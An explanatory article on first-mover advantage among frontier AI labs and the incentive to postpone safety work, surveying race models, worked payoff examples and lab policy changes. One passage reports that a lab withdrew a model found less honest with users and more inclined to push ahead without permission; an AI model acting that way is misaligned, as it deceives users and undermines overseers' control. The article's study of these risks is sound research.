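# First-mover advantage in frontier AI development and the incentive to postpone safety work

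## Why being first can pay, and why safety work can wait

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. A lab that reaches a new level of capability before its rivals may win customers, money and a head start on its next model. If it rushed past safety problems to get there, much of the risk falls on people with no stake in the company. Many researchers worry that this combination leads labs to put off safety work. How far it does so depends on how much a lab gains by being first and how long it can stay ahead.

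First-mover advantage is the extra value a lab gets from reaching a market or a capability threshold before its rivals. A capability threshold is a level of ability that changes how much revenue a model can bring in or what harm it can do. In their safety policies, labs use the term more narrowly, for the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new protections. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine of them. Typical thresholds are the ability to help someone build a biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research at the level of a human expert.

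Automated research matters for earnings as well as for danger. A lab can use its best models to build its next ones faster, and this feedback loop could turn a small head start into a large one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter stating that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

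A lead is the time between one lab reaching a capability and the next lab reaching it. The prize gap is the difference in value between coming first and coming second. A longer lead doesn't always mean a larger prize gap. A lab three months ahead might sign up most of the large customers in that time and keep them for years, while a lab a year ahead might earn little extra if its customers all leave as soon as a cheaper model appears.

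### What a first mover gains, and what a follower saves

The standard account of first-mover advantage comes from business research. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed existing studies and identified three ways a pioneering firm can benefit. The firm can lead in technology, because it starts learning from experience sooner or wins a patent or research race. It can acquire scarce assets before its rivals do. And it can profit from switching costs, the money and trouble of changing suppliers. A frontier lab might have all three advantages: a model that already helps write its successor's code, long contracts for chips and electricity, and customers who have built their software around its products. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, written for a 2010 edition, added network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt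 it.

Latecomers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait to see which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may let them enter the market without matching the pioneer's investments, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. A lab that catches up more cheaply by learning from the leader's models, methods or products is called a fast follower.

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes his team's study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. (Fourteen of the products had not yet been copied, so the team used the innovating firms' estimates for those.) Costs varied widely, with imitation costing less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation for about half of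 the products. For roughly one in seven, the imitator saved nothing, often because the innovator had know-how that was not disclosed in patents. Patents gave only limited protection, since rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

Some general findings on first-mover advantage favour followers in frontier AI. Lieberman warns in his entry that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to overtake the pioneer. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that the European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their edge in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Pioneers can also lose talent, since employees can move. But Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*,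 noted that learning and lead time typically protect an innovator better than patents do, and those are the protections a frontier lab is most likely to have. The older studies also can't settle what a research feedback loop would do, because none of the chemical firms Mansfield studied sold a product that could take over the firm's own research.

Studies of first-mover advantage often picked their "pioneers" from among the firms that had survived, and treated a large market share as proof that going first had helped. Lieberman and Montgomery's 1998 retrospective describes a reanalysis of 90 tests for first-mover advantage, which examined four questionable research methods, including the use of market share to measure success. A test had a 99% chance of finding that pioneers did better if it used all four methods, and an 8% chance if it used none. Anyone who infers the value of being first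 in AI from the labs that are rich today risks repeating the mistake.

### Two things that "delay" can mean

Safety work includes alignment research (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards, monitoring, and protection of model weights (the files a thief would need to run a copy). Postponing safety work means doing it later, faster or with fewer resources than the lab would choose if it had no rivals. Holding back a model means delaying its training, internal use or release for any reason.

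People use "delay" both for holding back a model and for postponing safety work, which causes confusion, because a lab often does the first to avoid the second. Holding back a release also need not slow the lab's other development. In October 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it was less honest with users than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company still hoped to train future models from the same base.

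Labs can postpone safety work in several ways, the least visible of which is to give it a smaller share of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, improving capabilities and researching safety. All three run on the same chips, so a lab that gives more to one has less for the others. The timing of safety research matters as well as the total, because what a lab learns early can protect every later model.

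Shorter tests are easier to see from outside. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final models. That could be true, since better tools can do more in less time. By the definition above, a shorter test is a postponement only if OpenAI would have tested for longer without competitors close behind, and outsiders can't observe that directly.

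A lab can also release a model first and add safeguards afterwards. This conflicts with what labs have promised for their most dangerous models. OpenAI's policy, for instance, requires safeguards before release once a model reaches a "High" threshold, and during development once it reaches a "Critical" one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fixing problems after deployment also disrupts operations, and the measures available at that stage have limited effect. Finally, documentation can come late. Developers commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a "system card". If the card appears weeks after the model, the tests may have been sound, but nobody outside the lab could check them for flaws before the public started using the model.

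A well-run company would postpone safety work mostly because the lab gets the savings now, while much of the harm may come later and fall on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A lab that stops for extra tests also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the catastrophe risk that a lab's speed creates but others bear.

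### A race between two labs

In a simple example with made-up numbers, two labs are racing to reach the same capability threshold. Each can rush, by releasing its model at once and postponing safety work, or delay, by holding the model back until that work is done. First place is worth 100 and second place 40, so the prize gap is 60. If both labs make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one delays while the other rushes, the lab that delays has a 40% chance.

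Rushing also raises the risk of a catastrophe that leaves both labs with nothing. The risk is 3% if both delay, 4% if one rushes and 5% if both rush.

If both labs rush, each expects the average of the two prizes, 70, and has a 95% chance of surviving to collect it, so the expected value is 66.5. If both delay, the chance of survival rises to 97% and the expected value to 67.9. If only one delays, it expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, which the 4% risk reduces to 61.4. Its rival expects 76, which the same risk reduces to 73.0.

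| | Lab B rushes | Lab B delays |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A rushes | 66.5 each | A gets 73.0, B gets 61.4 |
| Lab A delays | A gets 61.4, B gets 73.0 | 67.9 each |

Lab A does better by rushing whatever Lab B does. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 66.5 by rushing and 61.4 by delaying. If Lab B delays, Lab A gets 73.0 by rushing and 67.9 by delaying. Lab B faces the same choice, so both rush, although both would prefer that both delay. This race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same term for the situation behind the July 2026 letter, whose signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the labs' inability to slow down alone. They asked for the means to pace development, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up. In the example, a common rule binding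 both labs to delay would leave each 1.4 better off.

Even if delaying alone removed the catastrophe risk entirely, a lab would still do better by rushing alongside its rival. Its expected payoff would be 64 if it delayed and 66.5 if both rushed. With a prize gap this large, the lost chance of winning outweighs anything the lab could gain from safety.

Suppose the value of second place rises to 95 and nothing else changes. If the rival rushes, a lab gets 93.1 by delaying and 92.6 by rushing. If the rival delays, it gets 94.6 by delaying and 94.1 by rushing. Delaying is now the better choice in both cases, so the dilemma disappears without any rule, pledge or change in the labs' motives.

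The switch happens at a prize gap of about 10, where the gain and loss from one lab's delay balance. The delay cuts the shared risk by one percentage point, which is worth about 1 when the prizes are close to 100. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth a tenth of the prize gap. That point depends on the other numbers. If a lone delay lowered the chance of winning by only five points, the break-even gap would be about 19.

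The payoffs count only the labs' gains and losses. Cutting catastrophe risk from 5% to 3% could matter a great deal to the public, but it adds only 1.4 to each lab's total. So even when the prize gap is small enough that labs choose to delay, they may delay for less time than other people would want.

Whether competition makes labs rush therefore depends on how much more first place is worth than second, an empirical question on which opinions differ widely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first to build artificial general intelligence takes everything. Under that assumption, even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because second place is worth so little and the loser would suffer the winner's catastrophe anyway. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes a much less extreme view. He told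 Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats".

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show which assumptions produce a race, but not whether those assumptions hold. In the two-lab example, each lab chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously, and the threat of racing later can persuade both to go slower now. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the firms that build on a provider's model generally raises spending on safety, because those firms bear some of the costs when the model fails.

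Experiments put people into a race and record what they choose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used this approach to study whether people respond mainly to the risk, to their own willingness to take risks or to their position in the race. Researchers can control the payoffs in an experiment but not in a market. However, a volunteer in a game has far less at stake than a board making decisions worth billions. Past scientific and industrial races had real stakes and known outcomes, but they involved different technology.

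Measurements of AI capability can show when a lab was ahead, but not how much its lead was worth. Sales, prices and company valuations come closer to measuring the difference in reward between arriving first and arriving later, though a lab that arrives first may earn more simply because it is a better company.

Company records show what labs spent, how long they tested and when they released, but seldom what a lab would have done without rivals, and the lab usually decides what to publish. Some written commitments explicitly tie a lab's safety decisions to what competitors do. City AM reported in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The revision is direct evidence of how the company thinks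 about rivals, but only its later decisions can show how much the clause changes what it does.

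## Models in which labs divide effort between speed and safety

In the two-lab example, each lab had only two options, and the chances of winning were made-up numbers. In formal models, each lab chooses its own mix of speed and safety, and its chance of winning is calculated from every lab's choice. These models grew out of older work on patent races. Around 1980, economists began relating market structure, such as the number of competing firms, to the speed of research, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. The loser of a patent race only misses the prize, but in the AI models a careless winner can cause a catastrophe for everyone.

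In the models below, as in the two-lab example, each lab chooses only once. This keeps the mathematics short but leaves out a lot of what real labs do.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

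Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the two are measured on the same scale. A team that is 0.3 ahead in capability can choose a safety level 0.3 higher than its rival's and still have the same score.

The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures only how bad it is to lose. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that with an enmity of 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the gap between first and second prize as a fraction of first prize. In the two-lab example, first place was worth 100 and second place 40, so enmity was 0.6.

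Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like as much safety as possible, since its expected payoff from winning equals its safety level, s. But if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e) × s. The two payoffs are equal when e × s = Δ, or s = Δ/e.

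The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it chose a higher level than Δ/e, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and take the lead. At lower levels, the runner-up would rather lose to the leader than win with a more dangerous AI.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of a disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%, and if enmity is 0.2, it falls to zero. Halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. If the top two teams are level and enmity is above zero, the winner takes no precautions.

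The leader in this model gains nothing from carelessness itself. It neglects safety only because a competitor is close behind, so the incentive to do so is a concern in an industry where competitors catch up quickly.

One response is to shrink the prize gap. Bova and colleagues added a "windfall clause" to the model, a commitment by every firm to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing hurts less because the losers also benefit from the donations. For example, suppose enmity is 1, firms pledge half the prize, and they regard the prize going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, effective enmity drops to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 20% to 32%. Firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. These benefits depend on the winner honoring the pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge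 that a firm with a windfall that large might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

Capabilities in Armstrong's model are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly level and nobody takes precautions. The authors calculated the average chance of a disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know. With µ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, their formulas give these figures:

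| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own. They then know only that a small cut in safety improves their odds, whereas a team that discovers a rival right behind it has a definite reason to cut a lot. The bottom two rows can swap places when µ and enmity are both low, because it can then be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

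This surprising result looks fragile because it assumes that the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, revealing capabilities may lead competitors to relax if they learn that they are far apart, or to race harder if they learn that they are close. A preliminary version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that public information is more dangerous than private information when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Public information is often safer when luck matters more, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning and only closely matched competitors still think it worthwhile.

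The 2022 version also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause harm, and risk rises as a result. Laggards cut more corners on safety than leaders, and each competitor has an incentive to free-ride on the others' precautions.

Frontier AI looks more like the noisy race. Labs can improve a model with more computing power or better algorithms, but they cannot predict when either will produce an advance. So Armstrong's result is a poor argument for keeping capabilities secret. Secrecy can also do damage that a one-shot model cannot represent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

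### Racing for a prize with negative value

Armstrong's teams give up speed when they choose safety, but they have no budget to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone. Spending more on safety therefore slows the firm's arrival at AGI.

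If the same resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its own resources to speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing.

A firm can rationally race to build AGI even if it would be better off with nobody building it. In a made-up example, AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300, and otherwise the firm that builds it gains 100. The winner expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues expects −90, because it still faces the 30% chance of losing 300. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects −55. Dziuda reasoned the same way in a 2026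 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, arguing that firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

The shared loss cancels out in the same way in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where each player decides when to move.

The argument fails if a firm makes the world sufficiently safer by dropping out. In the made-up example, a firm would do better to quit if its departure cut the chance of doom from 30% to below about 18%. A reduction that large might be realistic for one of two leading labs but is much less realistic for one of ten, which helps explain why the number of firms matters.

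The authors suggest that their model explains why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology and asking for regulation. A firm trapped in a race could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. But this behaviour isn't strong evidence for the model, because a lab that wanted regulation to keep newcomers out might say much the same. Critics of government intervention have warned that it could mainly protect incumbents.

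Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to an article from UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because developers have room to spend on safety as well as capability. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. The same article suggests that a government project that put safety ahead of speed could help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

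### From 18 months to 69

Gan's model, unlike the previous two, estimates how many months a race might save and how much risk it might add, though many of its numbers are assumptions. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each of three identical labs puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

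A lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever it decides. Capability research gets more productive as the models improve, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Most of the progress therefore comes late. In an 18-month takeoff, a lab needs about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. After a year of it at the normal rate, the hazard (the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes) is only 36% of what it would have been at each later level of capability. The hazard has two components. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and accumulates month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training something stronger whose properties nobody knows yet, and accumulates with each gain in capability. Gan writes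 the total as

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Delay is worthwhile only if the first effect is larger, which it usually is with Gan's numbers. At full speed, one extra month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083 (8.3% in the paper's units), cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 73%.

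Whether a lab accepts the delay depends on what the month costs it. Gan calls the hazard reduction a lab demands in return its "hurdle", which has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle (% a month) | Common rule for all three labs | Each lab racing |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | 0 | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 8.3 |

Discounting is the ordinary preference for getting money sooner, here at 3% a year. The hazard externality triples the hazard reduction that each of the three labs requires before it will wait, adding 0.50 to the original 0.25.

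The third part of the model is a contest for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, which one lab wins at the end of the period. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level, so a head start matters much less than in Armstrong's winner-take-all race. Under a common rule, the contest no longer matters, because some lab wins the prize however slowly they all go.

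In the model, racing labs finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. The rule would nearly halt capability research, reducing it to 0.06% of compute, though growth in compute would offset some of the reduction. A milder rule that delayed the finish by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. These results don't account for harm to anyone outside the labs.

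The 69 months is an output of Gan's model, but the 18 months is an input, so it doesn't predict how fast competition makes labs go. Gan took it, along with the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and then set the sensitivity of the contest (how much a head start improves the odds) to the value that would make them choose that share.

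Gan shows that if labs would race that fast when a month of delay is worth 8.3%, discounting and the hazard externality can't explain it, since they add up to a hurdle of only 0.75%. In this model, only the contest could account for the rest. If the contest were half as sensitive, labs would put 8% of compute into research, take 29 months and face a 49% probability of catastrophe. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put all the compute not reserved for safety into research and finish in under 15 months. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

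Changing either of two other assumptions could overturn the results. If safety research taught labs nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, as some forecasts predict, no level of contest sensitivity would make labs settle on 50% research. At the original sensitivity, they would race even faster than in Gan's baseline.

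### How much of the risk comes from the contest

First-mover advantage enters Gan's model through the contest. The probability of catastrophe is 75% when labs race, which is 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Without the contest, it would be 12% if labs still ignored each other's losses. By that measure, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91%.

But Gan also removed the two forces in the opposite order. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research while the contest continues, the probability falls from 75% to 33%. Ending the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as though every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large.

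Gan repeated the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The contest's share can be anywhere from 20% to 91% depending on the order, and no order is obviously correct. With the lower starting risk, the hazard externality accounts for a larger share on average. A reader who thinks a 75% starting risk is far too high should therefore put less weight on first-mover advantage and more on the fact that labs don't bear each other's losses.

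Gan took the 25% from a group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and regards it as cautious because it doesn't assume a fast takeoff. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The calibration fails at those levels because, once the full-speed risk is below about 12%, each month of delay prevents so little harm that discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs to put more than 50% of their effort into research.

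Labs in Gan's model can't cut their safety budgets, because he fixes safety at 5% of compute. He has to fix it because customers bring in no money in the model, so a lab with a free choice would put all its compute into safety. Competition instead shortens the time in which safety knowledge can build up. That is one way of postponing safety work, but the model doesn't include another, in which a lab shifts researchers from safety to products.

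Gan tested the effect of forcing every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety. The risk under racing fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the labs hadn't responded by racing faster, putting all their remaining compute into research. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the risk was 4%. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary safety audits AI companies agreed with the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race.

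### One lab slows down, or every lab shares

If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Still, the lab is only a third of the industry, so its restraint makes a meaningful difference.

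By Gan's formula, if one of the three labs went slowly on its own, its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. If all three promised to go slowly but nothing enforced the promise, each would gain by breaking it.

Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving more carefully, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. His baseline is exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't react to a small change but do slow down in response to a large one.

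Sharing research has a larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs in Gan's model would voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each lab's discoveries would also advance the whole industry and increase the danger, so each lab would consider all the hazard its research adds.

Sharing discoveries affects safety differently in Armstrong's model than in Gan's. In Armstrong's model, sharing would bring the teams level, and level teams take no precautions because each can still get ahead of an equal rival by cutting safety. In Gan's model, a lab can't get ahead this way because whatever it discovers immediately belongs to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend sharing discoveries, but as a way to reduce enmity.

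So the result holds only if labs share all their research continuously. If they published last year's work and kept this year's private, they might end up closely matched and still able to win, which is the worst position in Armstrong's model. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and that labs keep some research to themselves. His model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too.

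### Do more competitors mean less safety?

In all three models the usual answer is yes, but for different reasons, and each has an exception.

In Armstrong's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, they take less care if the gap between the best two is small, and adding teams makes a small gap more likely. The average gap is a third of the range of possible capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. When teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, adding teams also reduces safety, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them.

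If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. With µ = 1, where skill matters less, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the damage to dividing a fixed pool of resources. This assumption fits when labs compete for the same chips and the same few thousand researchers. It fits less well when a new lab brings in new investors and builds its own data centres. Both the number of firms and the total resources then increase, so the result for a fixed pool no longer shows how the risk changes.

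Gan models that second kind of entry, in which each new lab brings its own compute. Two labs would put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk. Three would put in 50% and face a 75% risk. Four would put in the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk, so a fifth would change nothing. If this pattern held in reality, merging three frontier labs into two would affect risk far more than keeping a sixth from joining five.

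These figures depend on the assumption that total hazard at a given pace is the same for any number of labs, so each lab is less dangerous in a larger industry. That is hard to believe if every lab is training its own potentially uncontrollable model. Gan also tried keeping each lab's hazard at a given pace constant as the number of labs grew. Adding labs beyond three could then make each one slow down, but total risk still rose as labs were added in every case he calculated, from one lab to five. He notes that this is a numerical finding, not a theorem.

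The leader's safety may depend more on how close its nearest rival is than on how many rivals it has. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, a new team that enters in third place has no effect on the leader's safety, while one that enters just behind the leader can greatly reduce it. Gan's model can't distinguish these cases because its labs are identical. For frontier AI, one company two weeks behind the leader might affect safety more than a dozen companies two years behind.

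The number of rivals might matter even less if labs could see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* allows for this, and its argument works for more than two firms. Once the technology is risky enough, the last firm still developing it would prefer to stop. When two firms remain, one can therefore stop, knowing that the other will see this and follow. The same reasoning applies when three firms remain, and so on for any number.

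## Models of when to release and when to hold back

A lab with a newly trained AI system can release it at once or keep testing. In models that include time, unlike the one-shot models above, a lab can wait for test results, watch how a rival's product fares, or slow down and speed up again. Waiting can then benefit the lab itself. Competition can remove that benefit, but it can also lead each lab to wait for the other to go first.

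### Releasing before the tests are finished

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms over two periods. Each firm has a new AI technology that may be unsafe. The firm can deploy it in the first period, or test it in that period and deploy it in the second if the tests find nothing wrong. The tests never flag a safe technology as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one.

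A firm with a safe technology earns a profit, which it splits with its rival if both are in the market. A firm that deploys an unsafe one pays for part of the damage and then withdraws it. Deployment is also a perfectly accurate test because everyone knows by the end of the first period whether a deployed technology is safe. The firms' risks are correlated because AI companies build their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one firm's technology suggests a flaw in the other's.

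The first-mover advantage is a larger market share. If one firm deploys early and the other deploys in the second period, the early firm keeps more than half of the market.

Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The whole market is worth 100 in each period, and a firm that supplies all of it with an unsafe technology must pay 500. The tests are perfect. With a correlation of 0.5, both technologies are safe 72% of the time, exactly one is safe 16% of the time, and neither is safe 12% of the time.

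Deploying in the first period is a bad bet on its own, with an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. Perfect tests would give the firms the same information for nothing, so their combined profit is highest if both wait. Whether they do depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

| Share the early firm keeps | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
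| 60% | Deploy 31.2, wait 44 | Deploy 34, wait 36.8 | Both wait |
| 70% | Deploy 38.4, wait 44 | Deploy 34, wait 29.6 | Both wait or both deploy early |
| 80% | Deploy 45.6, wait 44 | Deploy 34, wait 22.4 | Both deploy early |

With an 80% share, a firm that deploys early alone loses 20 in the first period. If both technologies are safe, which has a 72% probability, it gets 80 instead of 50 in the second period, so its expected gain there is 21.6. The net gain of 1.6 is enough to make both firms deploy early, and each ends up with 34 instead of 44.

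In the middle row, a firm would wait if it were sure its rival would too. Choi and colleagues attribute early deployment in this case to the fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait would prevent this, because neither firm would gain by breaking the promise, whereas in the bottom row both firms would break it.

In this example, racing becomes possible when the early firm keeps about 64% of the market and certain when it keeps about 78%. The threshold for certain racing is 81% if the two firms' risks are independent and 75% if they are identical. It is lower for identical risks because similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, so an early firm more often has a competitor to take customers from.

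The firms in this model race even though their tests are already perfect, so better testing would not help. This is a reason to doubt that better safety evaluations would slow releases by themselves.

The result depends on how the firms share liability. Two firms that deploy together each have half the market, and the model also halves what each pays if its technology is unsafe. If each had to pay the full 500, a firm deploying alongside a rival would expect to lose 16, and only one firm would deploy early even with an 80% share. Halving makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less sense for an AI system that a single criminal could use to cause a disaster.

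In the preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) lets firms release at any moment and also finds that they release earlier when the first mover gets a larger share of the market. If an AI system gets 63% of the way to its maximum quality in a year of development, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year, Qi's formulas imply that a firm with no rival would release after 29 months. With a rival, release comes after about nine months if the first firm gets 60% of the market, and after two or three months if it gets 80%. Firms in Qi's model pay for none of the harm they cause, so their only reason to wait is to improve the product.

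Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire because firms would submit their models for review earlier and could not improve them while they waited. The lost time for improvement is a fair concern about any review that freezes the product. But it is doubtful that firms would submit earlier, because a fixed wait shrinks the leader's and the follower's profits in the same proportion, giving neither a new reason to hurry.

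### Waiting for a rival to go first

Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which too few firms deploy early. This can happen when tests are unreliable and the firms' risks are closely related. A firm then learns more from watching its rival's launch than from testing its own product, and it can watch for free.

Suppose the risk is still 20% and the liability 500, but the tests catch only 85% of unsafe technologies. The two technologies are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and a firm that deploys before its rival keeps just 55% of the market. If both firms wait, each expects a payoff of 26.1. If only one deploys early, it expects 24 and its rival expects 36. If both deploy early, each expects 30.

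Waiting is better for each firm whatever the other does, so neither deploys early. Together they make 52, though they would make 60 if at least one deployed early. A larger first-mover advantage would solve this problem. If the early firm kept 80% of the market, both would deploy early and expect 30 each.

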